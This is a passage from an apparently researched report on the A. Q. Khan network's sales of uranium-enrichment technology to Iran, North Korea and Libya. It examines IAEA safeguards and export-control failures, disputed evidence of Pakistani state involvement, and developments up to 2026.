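The casting equipment was the most worrying item. Iran's papers from 1987 included a 15-page document on converting uranium hexafluoride to metal and casting it into hemispheres, a step in making weapon components. Iran said that the network had supplied the document without being asked and that it had never pursued the equipment. Inspectors saw no sign of such casting in Iran. Iran and Pakistan both deny that the network provided a weapon design, but suspicion persists because Khan offered one to Iraq and later sold one to Libya. One apparent piece of evidence against Iran was a mistake. Kerr (2004) pointed out in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* that a New York Times article had the CIA reporting sales of "weapons components"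 when the agency meant centrifuge components.

### The second round, 1993 to 1999

Iran assigned only three researchers to centrifuges between 1987 and 1993, and says it had no contact with the network after the first deliveries. Pakistan's government says instead that shipments began in 1989 and stopped in 1991. The IAEA's evidence fits Iran's version better, since members of the network confirmed in interviews that they made deliveries and held technical meetings after 1993.

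Iran said that the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993 and that its atomic energy organisation accepted. Members of the network gave a different account, and the IAEA could not establish who had made the first approach. Between 1994 and 1996 Iran received components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second set of P-1 drawings, apparently identical to the first. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million. Laufer lists the shipment as suspected P-2 parts, but Albright and Hinderstein, citing the Malaysian police report, describe it as two containers of P-1 centrifuges. The IAEA later found no credible evidence that Iran had bought any P-2 centrifuges or components in this period.

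The order was modest. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that 500 P-1s could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. The parts were also of poor quality. Iranian officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about them and ask technical questions. At one meeting, in Dubai in 1996, the network handed over a full set of drawings for the P-2, Pakistan's better centrifuge, to make up for the bad components.

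### Why safeguards missed the purchases

IAEA inspectors visited Iran throughout these years and checked the nuclear material it had declared, but centrifuge drawings and parts are not nuclear material. Iran tested its first machines at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre, which also housed a research reactor known to the inspectors. In 1995 it moved the work to a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, which belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran did not declare the workshop, and did not have to as long as it ran the machines without uranium and had no plans to introduce any.

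By Iran's account, that changed in 1999, when its engineers first fed uranium hexafluoride into a centrifuge there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) sets out the duties Iran had broken:

- It imported natural uranium in 1991, including a tonne of uranium hexafluoride, without reporting it.
- It used some of the gas to test centrifuges in 1999 and 2002, and did not report the enriched and depleted uranium that resulted.
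- It neither declared the Kalaye workshop, by then a pilot enrichment plant, nor supplied its design.

The IAEA also listed secret work on laser enrichment and plutonium separation. According to the agency's safeguards statement for 2005, its board found that Iran's breaches amounted to non-compliance.

Iran broke no safeguards rule by buying drawings from the network in 1987 and parts for 500 centrifuges in the 1990s, or by importing maraging steel and high-strength aluminium to make its own machines. Nor did it break one when it began building two enrichment plants at Natanz in 2001 without reporting them, because it had not accepted the IAEA's 1992 rule on early reporting and the older 180-day deadline still applied. An Additional Protocol would have covered Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran signed one only in December 2003. Even that would not have covered the steel and aluminium,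 because they were dual-use goods.

Export controls did not stop the sellers in Pakistan and Dubai either. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but Albright and Hinderstein find that Western governments did little about it. The IAEA had its own clue from 1995, when inspectors in Iraq found the memo about Khan's offer and his Dubai company. The agency questioned Iraqi and Pakistani officials. Khan and his government denied to journalists that they had made the offer, and the matter was still unresolved when inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The offer, which Iraq had rejected, was good evidence that Khan's technology was for sale, though it could not have led anyone to a workshop in Tehran.

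### What Iran admitted, and when

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile identified Natanz as a nuclear site, and the IAEA began asking questions. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged two plants there, a smaller one that would hold about 1,000 centrifuges and a larger one that would hold more than 50,000. Inspectors who saw the machines that month recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications.

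Iran at first said that it had begun its research only in 1997, relying on published literature and computer simulation, and had not tested any centrifuges with uranium. The IAEA's experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz this way. In August 2003 Iran changed its account, dating the programme to 1985 and saying that a foreign intermediary had supplied P-1 drawings around 1987. In October, after the IAEA's board had demanded a full declaration, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium in 1999 and 2002. It had earlier tried to hide the use of 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride by blaming its loss on leaking valves.

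Iran described its October letter as a full picture of its nuclear activities, but the letter left out the P-2. In January 2004, after further questions from inspectors, Iran acknowledged having P-2 drawings. It first said that it had received them in 1994, then around 1995, and finally in 1996. It also maintained that it had done no work on the P-2 until 2002. The IAEA was sceptical in 2004 because the contractor hired for the work had modified the design remarkably quickly for someone who had only just seen it. In 2007 the IAEA found Iran's account of the declared work consistent with its own findings, but it was still checking whether Iran had declared everything.

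Meanwhile Iran had been clearing out the Kalaye workshop. It kept inspectors away in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples in March. By the time inspectors were allowed to sample in August, Iran had moved the equipment elsewhere and renovated one of the buildings.

### Tracing the parts by their particles

The renovation did not remove all the evidence. Work with uranium hexafluoride leaves microscopic particles on machinery, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle. The share of uranium-235 shows how enriched the material is. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so a raised level suggests that the plant used uranium recycled from spent fuel. Two sets of equipment that carry a similar mix of particles may have come from the same place.

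By late 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples in Iran. Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent, but inspectors found particles enriched to as much as 70 per cent, with many at around 36 and 54 per cent. Either Iran was hiding uranium or an enrichment plant, or the particles had come from abroad. Iran said they had arrived on imported parts, which contradicted its earlier claim that it had built the programme from published literature.

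Several findings supported this explanation. Imported components carried both low-enriched and highly enriched particles, while parts made in Iran carried mainly low-enriched ones. Samples from the imported parts and the Kalaye workshop contained almost no depleted uranium, which an enrichment plant produces in large quantities. Inspectors found particles enriched to about 54 per cent on the imported components and also inside the pilot plant at Natanz, which had not yet started operating when they took the sample. Many particles had raised levels of uranium-236. Some of the results that the IAEA received from "a possible country of origin" also showed raised levels, though the level differed.

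The IAEA avoided naming the supplying country in its early reports. Albright and Hinderstein identify it as Pakistan, and describe the board's September 2003 appeal for help from all countries as diplomatic code for Pakistan. The match was incomplete. Information from the supplying country suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from elsewhere, and samples from a site abroad where the network had stored the components showed no nuclear material. In 2004 the IAEA judged that the evidence tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination. A year later it acknowledged that a definitive conclusion about all of it would be hard to reach. The particles alone would not have proved the Pakistani connection, but the centrifuge design and the interviews with network members also supported it.

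The contamination also helped the inspectors legally. The IAEA has limited authority to investigate suspected weapons work unless it can show some connection with nuclear material, and the particles on the imported parts supplied that connection.

### How much the network contributed

Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. The IAEA experts' verdict on Natanz partly supports them, since it shows that Iran needed outside knowledge, though not that it needed everything it bought. The drawings spared its engineers many difficult years of research. The hardware was less useful, and Iran was still struggling to make reliable P-1s more than a decade after the first delivery.

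Much of the later progress was Iran's own. It reported successful P-1 tests at the end of the 1990s, then bought more vacuum equipment and special metals and set up a chain of workshops, most of them owned by military industrial organisations. Iran's nuclear officials held no known meetings with the network after June 1999. By November 2007, almost four years after Khan's arrest, Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164 machines. This was nearly six times as many centrifuges as the network had supplied parts for. Iran said it had reached 4.8 per cent enrichment, although the highest level in the IAEA's samples was 4.0 per cent.

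The P-2 work followed a similar course. The contractor decided that Iran could not make the steel rotor in the drawings, so he built a shorter one from carbon composite. He could find most materials in Iran but needed magnets from abroad. He obtained 150 and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders.

Without Khan, Iran would probably have needed years longer, but it might have found centrifuge designs elsewhere, as Iraq did when it obtained blueprints from German engineers. Albright and Hinderstein's judgement may therefore be a little too strong. Khan's particular contribution was a tested design and someone to ask when it did not work, and Iran kept that knowledge despite the later crackdown on the network.

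### The programme since June 2025

Nobody outside Iran now knows how much enrichment capacity it has. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors had been monitoring. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and they have never seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency also cannot establish the present size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate,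 from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

A new war broke out on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). By mid-November Iran had still not let them into the sites bombed in 2025. Iran's stated reason is that it will not discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

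The two governments also disagree about what Iran may keep. In October, US Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war, according to Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. On 6 December, its mission in Vienna also rejected a 3 per cent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that no binding international agreement sets one, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026).

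## North Korea: enrichment technology, missiles and the role of Pakistan's government

The sale to North Korea is the least documented of the network's three. IAEA inspectors could question officials and sample the machines in Iran, but North Korea denied for years that it was enriching uranium and expelled the inspectors in 2009. The public record therefore depends on Khan, Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf, American intelligence agencies, and what North Korean officials later chose to show visitors. All of these sources had an interest in how the sale was portrayed.

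The sale also took place while Pakistan's government was buying ballistic missiles from North Korea, and Khan's laboratory worked on missiles as well as centrifuges. This sale therefore gives more reason than any other to question whether he was a private trader.

### What Khan supplied

By early 2004 Khan had reportedly signed a statement accepting responsibility for the transfers. Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, quotes it as covering "old and discarded" centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some depleted uranium hexafluoride. Musharraf (2006), in *In the Line of Fire*, writes that Khan transferred nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a flow meter and special oils, and provided coaching that included visits to secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier Musharraf had told the New York Times "probably a dozen", according to SpaceWar's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably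 A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). American officials told the newspaper that a dozen centrifuges could not produce much bomb fuel but would have let North Korea copy the design.

Khan and Musharraf both said that centrifuges and technical help went to North Korea, and their agreement is fairly strong evidence because they ended up blaming each other. The number of machines and the dates are much less certain. Pakistani officials told reporters that the nuclear transfers began in 1997, while Khan spoke of at least six years of help. Pakistan has admitted that some of the help continued after Musharraf became army chief in October 1998.

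Khan's later claims are weaker. In papers that reached the Washington Post in 2009, he said that North Korea had built a plant to make uranium hexafluoride and might have had "3,000 or even more" centrifuges by 2002. Nobody could independently corroborate this, as Gulf News' *North Korea may be ahead of game* noted when it republished the Post's story. Khan also said that North Korean officials had shown him three dismantled nuclear weapons in 1999.

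The analyst Jeffrey Lewis disputes both numbers in 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America's DPRK Policy* (2010). Khan lost control of his laboratory in early 2001, so he was probably guessing at North Korea's progress from Pakistan's own, where 3,000 machines was a standard unit. Three bombs would have needed far more plutonium than 8.5 kilograms, the top of the revised American estimate. Khan also had a motive to exaggerate, since his help would look less harmful if North Korea already had the bomb. His claim about the gas plant has some outside support. According to the Congressional Research Service, American and IAEA officials strongly suspected that the network had carried North Korean uranium hexafluoride to Libya.

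### What American intelligence believed

In 1992 North Korea promised South Korea that it would not enrich uranium. Two years later it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, freezing its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Enriching uranium with centrifuges offered North Korea another way to produce material for nuclear weapons while the plutonium programme was frozen.

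In June 2002 American intelligence agencies thought the enrichment programme was still largely research. In July they received information that North Korea had recently bought 150 tons of aluminium tubes from Russia, and by September they had concluded that it was moving to production. That autumn an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials and reported that they had admitted to the programme. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant, which might make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade. Washington stopped the fuel oil shipments, the Agreed Framework collapsed, and North Korea went back to producing plutonium.

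By 2007 the US intelligence agencies had weakened their assessment. They had "high confidence" that North Korea had sought parts for a large centrifuge programme, but only "mid-confidence" that the programme existed. They had never publicly identified a plant. North Korea had given the United States samples of the aluminium tubes, which had gone into two conventional weapons systems. One sample reportedly carried traces of enriched uranium from an unknown source.

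Lewis argued in 2010 that supporters of the decision to confront North Korea were using Khan's guesses to justify it. Later evidence, some of it from Lewis himself, gives more support to the 2002 estimate that North Korea was building an enrichment plant. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, reproduce a 2002 satellite image of a building under construction at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Researchers publicly identified the building as an enrichment plant in 2018. The image cannot show when North Korea installed centrifuges there or how many, so the estimate's forecast for the middle of the decade remains unconfirmed.

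### The hall at Yongbyon and the plants since

In September 2009 North Korea told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. On 12 November 2010 it showed three visitors from Stanford University an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. One was the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, whose hosts on six earlier trips had denied any such work. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he expected a few small cascades but found a clean, modern plant. The chief process engineer said it held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and could produce 8,000 SWU a year. That is four SWU a year per centrifuge, which is within the published range for early centrifuges.

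The best evidence in the case is the account of Hecker, an expert who saw the centrifuges himself. He could not confirm that they were running, though, and the capacity figure came only from the plant's engineer, who said the plant was making reactor fuel. Hecker calculated that after some re-piping it could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

The engineer also said that the centrifuges were not P-1s and that their rotors contained iron, which led Hecker to think they were most likely P-2s. North Korea claimed to have made every component itself but gave Hecker no concrete answers when he asked how. He believed the country had begun enrichment work perhaps as early as the 1970s or 1980s but had not pushed it hard until it dealt with Khan. He also cited evidence that North Korean specialists had trained at Khan's laboratory. This evidence and the type of machine make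 a Pakistani origin for the design very likely.

As in Iran, the network's few sample machines cannot account for the size of the later plant. North Korea must have made thousands of parts itself or bought them from other suppliers, and export controls blocked some of its attempts to buy materials. Germany stopped the aluminium tubing in 2003. Khan said that North Korea's envoy in Islamabad, Kang Tae-yun, tried to buy maraging steel from Russia in 1997. The British authorities impounded a sample of the steel that was sent by British Airways.

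Nobody outside North Korea had noticed the hall before the government revealed it, although Hecker had visited the building in 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel. He warned that a plant of equal or greater size might exist elsewhere, and one was later found at Kangson.

North Korea has since greatly expanded its enrichment facilities. On 3 June 2026, state media showed Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). The IAEA places the plant at Yongbyon and thinks it could house up to 28 cascades (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). An annex at Kangson seems to have started operating in January (The Star, *New nuclear facilities emerge*, 2026). By late October, builders had finished the exterior of another extension to the original Yongbyon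 hall.

The research organisation VERTIC estimates North Korea's total enrichment capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is more than eleven times the capacity figure Hecker heard in 2010. It is an outside estimate of a programme that no inspector has visited for 17 years, and it covers only Yongbyon and Kangson, so it may be too low if there are other sites. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

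### Were centrifuges part of the payment for missiles?

Pakistan and North Korea had worked together on ballistic missiles since about 1992. Clary thinks Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's 1993 visit to Pyongyang probably started their cooperation on liquid-fuelled missiles. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) describes a long rivalry in which Khan's laboratory pursued enriched uranium and liquid-fuelled missiles while the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission pursued plutonium and solid-fuelled ones. The missile work therefore gave North Korean engineers a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory that held the centrifuges.

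A common theory is that Pakistan ran so short of foreign currency in 1996 that it traded enrichment technology for North Korea's Nodong missiles. Musharraf flatly denies this and says the government paid "hard cash". Deccan Herald's *Pak helped N Korea build nukes* reports that Khan described a tacit agreement between the two governments, under which his laboratory advised on centrifuges and North Korea helped to fit nuclear warheads to missiles.

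Clary doubts the barter theory. By 1997 Pakistan had better, solid-fuelled missiles from China, and its defence budget was nearly $3 billion, so it could surely have found the money. At least some of the trade was for money. According to Fox News (2015), Khan recalled that after a brief war with India in 1999, Pakistan tried to return some North Korean missiles to avoid paying for them, and then paid.

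The most direct evidence for a swap is a letter to Khan dated 15 July 1998, apparently from Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's arms trade. Khan gave it to the British journalist Simon Henderson, and the Washington Post published it in 2011. *For the Love of Money* (Henderson, 2011) says the letter lists payments of cash and jewellery worth more than $3 million for two Pakistani generals. The writer also asks Khan to hand over the "agreed documents, components" so that they can go back on the plane that delivers missile components.

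Pakistani officials call the letter a forgery. Both generals deny it. One of them, the former army chief Jehangir Karamat, said he would "have to be mad" to approve such a transfer, according to The Express Tribune's *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets* (2011). Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of the network, thought the letter's substance "makes a lot of sense", according to North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*. TIME cautioned that no news organisation could fully vouch for the letter.

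The best argument that the memo is genuine comes from an unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), who notes that it embarrasses Khan too. Jon treats Khan as the man in charge of the shipments, although Khan was by then claiming that foreign traders had acted without him. Jon also accuses Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, of interfering with the trade and of trying to kill Kang, whose wife had been shot dead in Islamabad (accidentally, according to a Pakistani military inquiry). A forger working for Khan would probably have left all this out. The specialist suggests that Pakistan may well have bought its missiles for cash, as Musharraf says, and bartered for the missile factory that North Korea helped it set up.

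If the letter is genuine, the bribes are hard to reconcile with either side's account. North Korea would hardly have needed to bribe generals if Pakistan's government had agreed to trade centrifuges. But if the head of the army took money to allow the transfer, Khan was not acting without the state's knowledge.

### Did Khan act alone?

In his US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, Clary (2005) argues that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". In passages quoted by Dawn, Clary reasons that the state would have run great risks for very little gain. The clearest beneficiaries were Khan and his associates, who had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Musharraf goes further and writes that neither the army nor any past government knew of the sales.

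Clary's 2004 article explains how Khan could have acted alone. Four government agencies screened the nuclear programme's ordinary staff, but senior officials needed clearance only from their own organisations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. The officers who guarded his laboratory were close to retirement and hoped for jobs there afterwards. He could order planes and get containers through customs because he had delivered what the country most wanted. These conditions make a lone operation believable, and they also show how little the government had done to find out what he was doing.

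Musharraf's memoir contradicts his claim that nobody knew. In early 1999, as army chief, he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts were visiting Khan's laboratory disguised as missile engineers and getting secret briefings on centrifuges. He questioned Khan, who denied it. Later, after a tip about "irregular" cargo, his men searched a chartered plane bound for North Korea but found nothing, because somebody had warned Khan's people. Musharraf retired Khan from the laboratory in March 2001 but made him an adviser with a minister's rank. He also admits that Islamabad's governing circles knew of Khan's unexplained wealth and largely ignored it. At the least, Musharraf had strong suspicions more than four years before he opened a formal investigation in November 2003.

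Those who think senior officers approved the sales point to how long the sales lasted and how much equipment was moved, sometimes on military cargo planes. They also cite official visits to Pyongyang, including one by Karamat in December 1997. The visits prove little, since the two countries had an open-ended arms trade to discuss. The use of military planes is better evidence, but it shows only that the military carried the crates, and commanders may not have known what was in them.

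Khan's statements are the most explicit evidence of the government's role. In Arab News' *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*, he says Musharraf asked him to make his 1999 trip to North Korea and an army general went with him on a special plane, although the stated purpose was to buy missiles. But Khan had withdrawn his 2004 televised confession and was fighting the government in court, and he blamed different people at different times. Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or American intelligence officers question him, so no outside investigator could test his story against the documents.

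A view between these positions is that the state gave Khan great freedom and preferred not to look at what he did with it. A history of the network reposted online as *end of aq network* (2009) takes roughly this view and warns that the official account of "one errant man" cannot be taken at face value. The evidence supports the argument that no single explanation covers all the sales. The scholar Hassan Abbas, who once worked in Pakistan's security establishment, makes this argument, according to *The Paradoxical State*, Open Magazine's review of his book.

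### Three customers, three answers

For Iran, the theory of official approval usually centres on General Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, who favoured an alliance with Tehran. Khan claimed that Beg had promised Iran several nuclear weapons in 1989 or 1990 in return for ten years of Pakistan's defence budget. He said the government then ordered him to send two old centrifuges and some drawings as a consolation. Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, find both claims unbelievable. The dates also don't match Beg's tenure, since the network made its offer in 1987, under Zia, and handed over the P-2 drawings in 1996. Beg or others may still have sympathised. According to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009), Khan said in a 2009 television interview that he and other senior officials had guided Iran to the suppliers.

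The first sale needed no official help, because anyone with access could carry drawings and a few parts out of the country. Official neglect matters more in explaining the transfers of the 1990s. Musharraf writes that around 1994 and 1995 Khan sent 200 P-1 centrifuges to Dubai, a loss that a working inventory should have revealed. The IAEA's questions about Khan's offer to Iraq also gave the government a reason to check.

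The view that Khan acted alone is hardest to defend in the case of North Korea. Pakistan's government had its own dealings with Pyongyang, which it conducted through his laboratory and on aircraft it could control. Even Clary, who doubts that Pakistan bartered centrifuge technology for missiles, finds a missile deal a more rational motive than any suggested for Iran or Libya. The evidence that the government approved the centrifuge transfers still consists of Khan's word and the disputed letter. But Musharraf's own account is enough to show neglect, since he says flights to collect missiles continued after he had heard that North Koreans were learning about centrifuges.

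The theory that Pakistan's government approved Khan's sales is weakest for Libya. Clary puts Libya's payments at $50 million to $100 million and notes that Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for up to 40 missiles. He cannot see why Pakistan would have taken such a risk for so little. Much of the Libyan work also took place outside Pakistan, and it continued after Khan was removed from his laboratory. Musharraf admits that he expected the removal to end the problem, and that Khan instead seems to have worked "more vigorously" through Dubai. The government's neglect still helped the network, since a nuclear weapon design reached Libya.

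"Private" therefore describes the Libyan sale well, the Iranian sale fairly well, and the North Korean sale poorly. The difference matters because controls on rogue individuals have to act at different points from controls on governments. To stop Khan as an individual, Pakistan needed outside vetting of its senior scientists, a count of its discarded centrifuges, customs officers free to open his containers, and an export-control law, which had existed only in draft since 2000. Musharraf's search of the plane was a control of this kind, but it failed because of a leak from inside.

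None of these measures would have worked if the army's leaders had approved the shipment, because the people checking the cargo answered to them. In that case, only other governments could have applied pressure, through aid, sanctions or objections to the missile trade itself. The United States had that leverage, and Musharraf writes that broad American sanctions would have been "disastrous". But after the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed his help against al-Qaeda and imposed sanctions only on Khan's laboratory. Western officials had warned Pakistan about Khan for years, but Clary notes that they never provided intelligence it could act on, and that Pakistani officials saw the warnings as another attempt to hold back Pakistan's own bomb.

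## Libya: an enrichment plant ordered from private suppliers

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. It ordered a complete enrichment plant, which Albright and Hinderstein estimate could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. This is the best documented of the three sales because Libya, after renouncing its weapons programme in December 2003, let inspectors examine its equipment, question its staff and see details of what it had paid the network.

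### From a declined offer to an order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since July 1980. It had declared only a Soviet-built research reactor and a small test assembly, both at Tajura, near Tripoli. It had also imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, although it never bought a power reactor that could have used it. In 1982 it asked the IAEA for help in producing uranium fluorides, which include the gas used in centrifuges. The agency did not provide this help, but it ran a small training project in fluoride chemistry in 1985, according to its report of May 2004. By then Libyan scientists were secretly converting small batches of uranium at the Tajura site.

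Libya began its own centrifuge work in the early 1980s with the help of a European expert, but the team had not produced a working machine by the time the expert left in 1992. In January 1984, three years before the network's offer to Iran, Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what making nuclear material would require, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought the project demanded more skill and industry than Libya had, and Libya declined.

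Talks resumed in 1989 and led to a deal. In January 1991 Libya received drawings and some components for the P-1, but no complete centrifuges, and its leaders decided that the information was not worth what they had paid. By Libya's account, a 1992 UN Security Council embargo then prevented the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later saw it there and received some of it, which helps explain why most of the goods in Iran's mid-1990s purchase were ones Libya had ordered.

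Libya went back to the network in 1995. The IAEA's history of the programme, published in 2008, gives the main deliveries:

- In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more.
- In September 2000 it received two P-2 centrifuges. It then ordered 5,000, and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment.
- In September 2000 and February 2001 it received three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, about two tonnes in all.
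- In late 2001 it acquired a precision machine workshop.
- In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.
- From December 2002 parts for the P-2s arrived in large quantities.

Libya said it had successfully tested a single P-1 by October 2000. It then began to install three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but moved the equipment elsewhere in April 2002 for security reasons. The IAEA described one cascade as complete in 2004, but reported in its 2008 history that none was. The three cascades needed 92 machines in total, but the parts for the 200 extra P-1s had come without rotors or magnets. If the 20 assembled machines were the only usable ones, Libya could have completed at most one of the two smaller cascades.

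Libya also said it had never put uranium into any of the machines. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on the equipment, as they had in Iran. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge components to test, and the results helped persuade the agency that the particles had arrived with the imported machines.

The early history is less certain than the later history. In December 2003 Libya gave inspectors a four-page chronology that left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them in early 2007 from members of the network, and Libya then supplied the details. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not suggest that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. The IAEA judged Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent" with its findings. It called the account of the 1991 deal only "not inconsistent", meaning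 that it had found nothing to contradict Libya's statements but had too little information to confirm them.

As in Iran, buying centrifuge parts broke no safeguards rule. Libya breached its safeguards obligations by importing and processing uranium without reporting it, and by failing to declare facilities in time, including a pilot centrifuge plant. The IAEA admitted that it had no "actionable information" on the programme. Controls on the suppliers were the only possible way to stop the purchases before 2003.

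### One order, from the drawings to the port

A P-2 has roughly a hundred different components, so 10,000 of them required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein report that about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East made these parts. The IAEA's list, which also includes other suppliers and intermediaries, covers 13 countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of these belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when Libya placed the order, so gaps in the group's membership explain only part of the failure.

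The best-known supplier is Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company that made about 15 per cent of the components. A statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes the company's role in the order and relies heavily on what Tahir, Khan's lieutenant in Dubai, told investigators.

The design came from Pakistan. IAEA experts found that the drawings in Libya resembled early European centrifuges, as expected if they derived from the designs Khan had copied in the Netherlands. European secrecy had failed to protect those designs by 1975. After that, only Pakistan could have stopped Khan from passing them on, and it had neither an export-control law nor much supervision of his laboratory. Customs checks would have been little use because a full set of drawings fitted on a compact disc.

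Tahir organised the work from Dubai. He had taken over his family's trading company in 1985 and met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. In 2001 he planned to make components in Turkey, but changed his mind and offered the work to Scomi, whose parent company served the oil industry. He presented it as an order for oil and gas parts. Nothing had yet crossed a border, so licensing officials had no shipment to examine.

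Scomi needed machine tools, and on Tahir's recommendation it hired a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a consultant in April 2002. Tinner equipped the factory with computer-controlled lathes and other machines from Britain and France, buying through his father and his brother's Swiss company. Such exports could fall under the dual-use rules, which cover the more precise machine tools and require an end-user statement. But Scomi was a real manufacturer that also made car parts, so a statement naming it as the user would have been false only about the machines' purpose. To discover that, someone would have had to visit the factory after delivery and recognise what it was making, and few governments made such visits.

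The metal attracted even less attention. Scomi bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tubes and bars from a German company's Singapore subsidiary, in grades that did not require a licence. Germany had a catch-all control, which it used in 2003 to stop the aluminium tubing for North Korea. But the Scomi sale was between companies in Singapore and Malaysia, so German officials might not have seen it. The declared customer also gave them no reason for suspicion.

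At the factory in Shah Alam, about 30 employees made 14 types of component. Once the staff had finished each part, Tinner collected the drawings and deleted the copies on the computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

The police concluded that Scomi's managers did not know what they were making and had broken no law. Malaysia's atomic energy act did not cover such components, and the country had no general export-control law until 2010. Malaysian nuclear experts who studied photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge, because many other machines use similar parts. These findings were convenient for the government. Dawn reported that the prime minister, who called the parts "generic", was the father of the parent company's largest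 shareholder. But Albright and Hinderstein, who had no such interest, also thought Scomi's owners seemed unaware of the network. The company made only stationary parts, so its staff never saw the rotor, the part most likely to identify the machine as a centrifuge.

The police were less convincing when they argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not control equipment such as centrifuge components. Article III.2 does cover specially designed enrichment equipment, though it would not have obliged Malaysia to refuse a sale to Libya, which officially had all its nuclear material under safeguards. The Additional Protocol, which Malaysia had not signed, would have required it to report exports of trigger-list equipment. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that this would have caught the network, because a government cannot report centrifuge parts if the exporter has declared them as something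 else. They think reports on dual-use goods would be more useful, because smugglers are more likely to export these under a licence obtained by lying about their intended use, which would at least give the IAEA a record to check.

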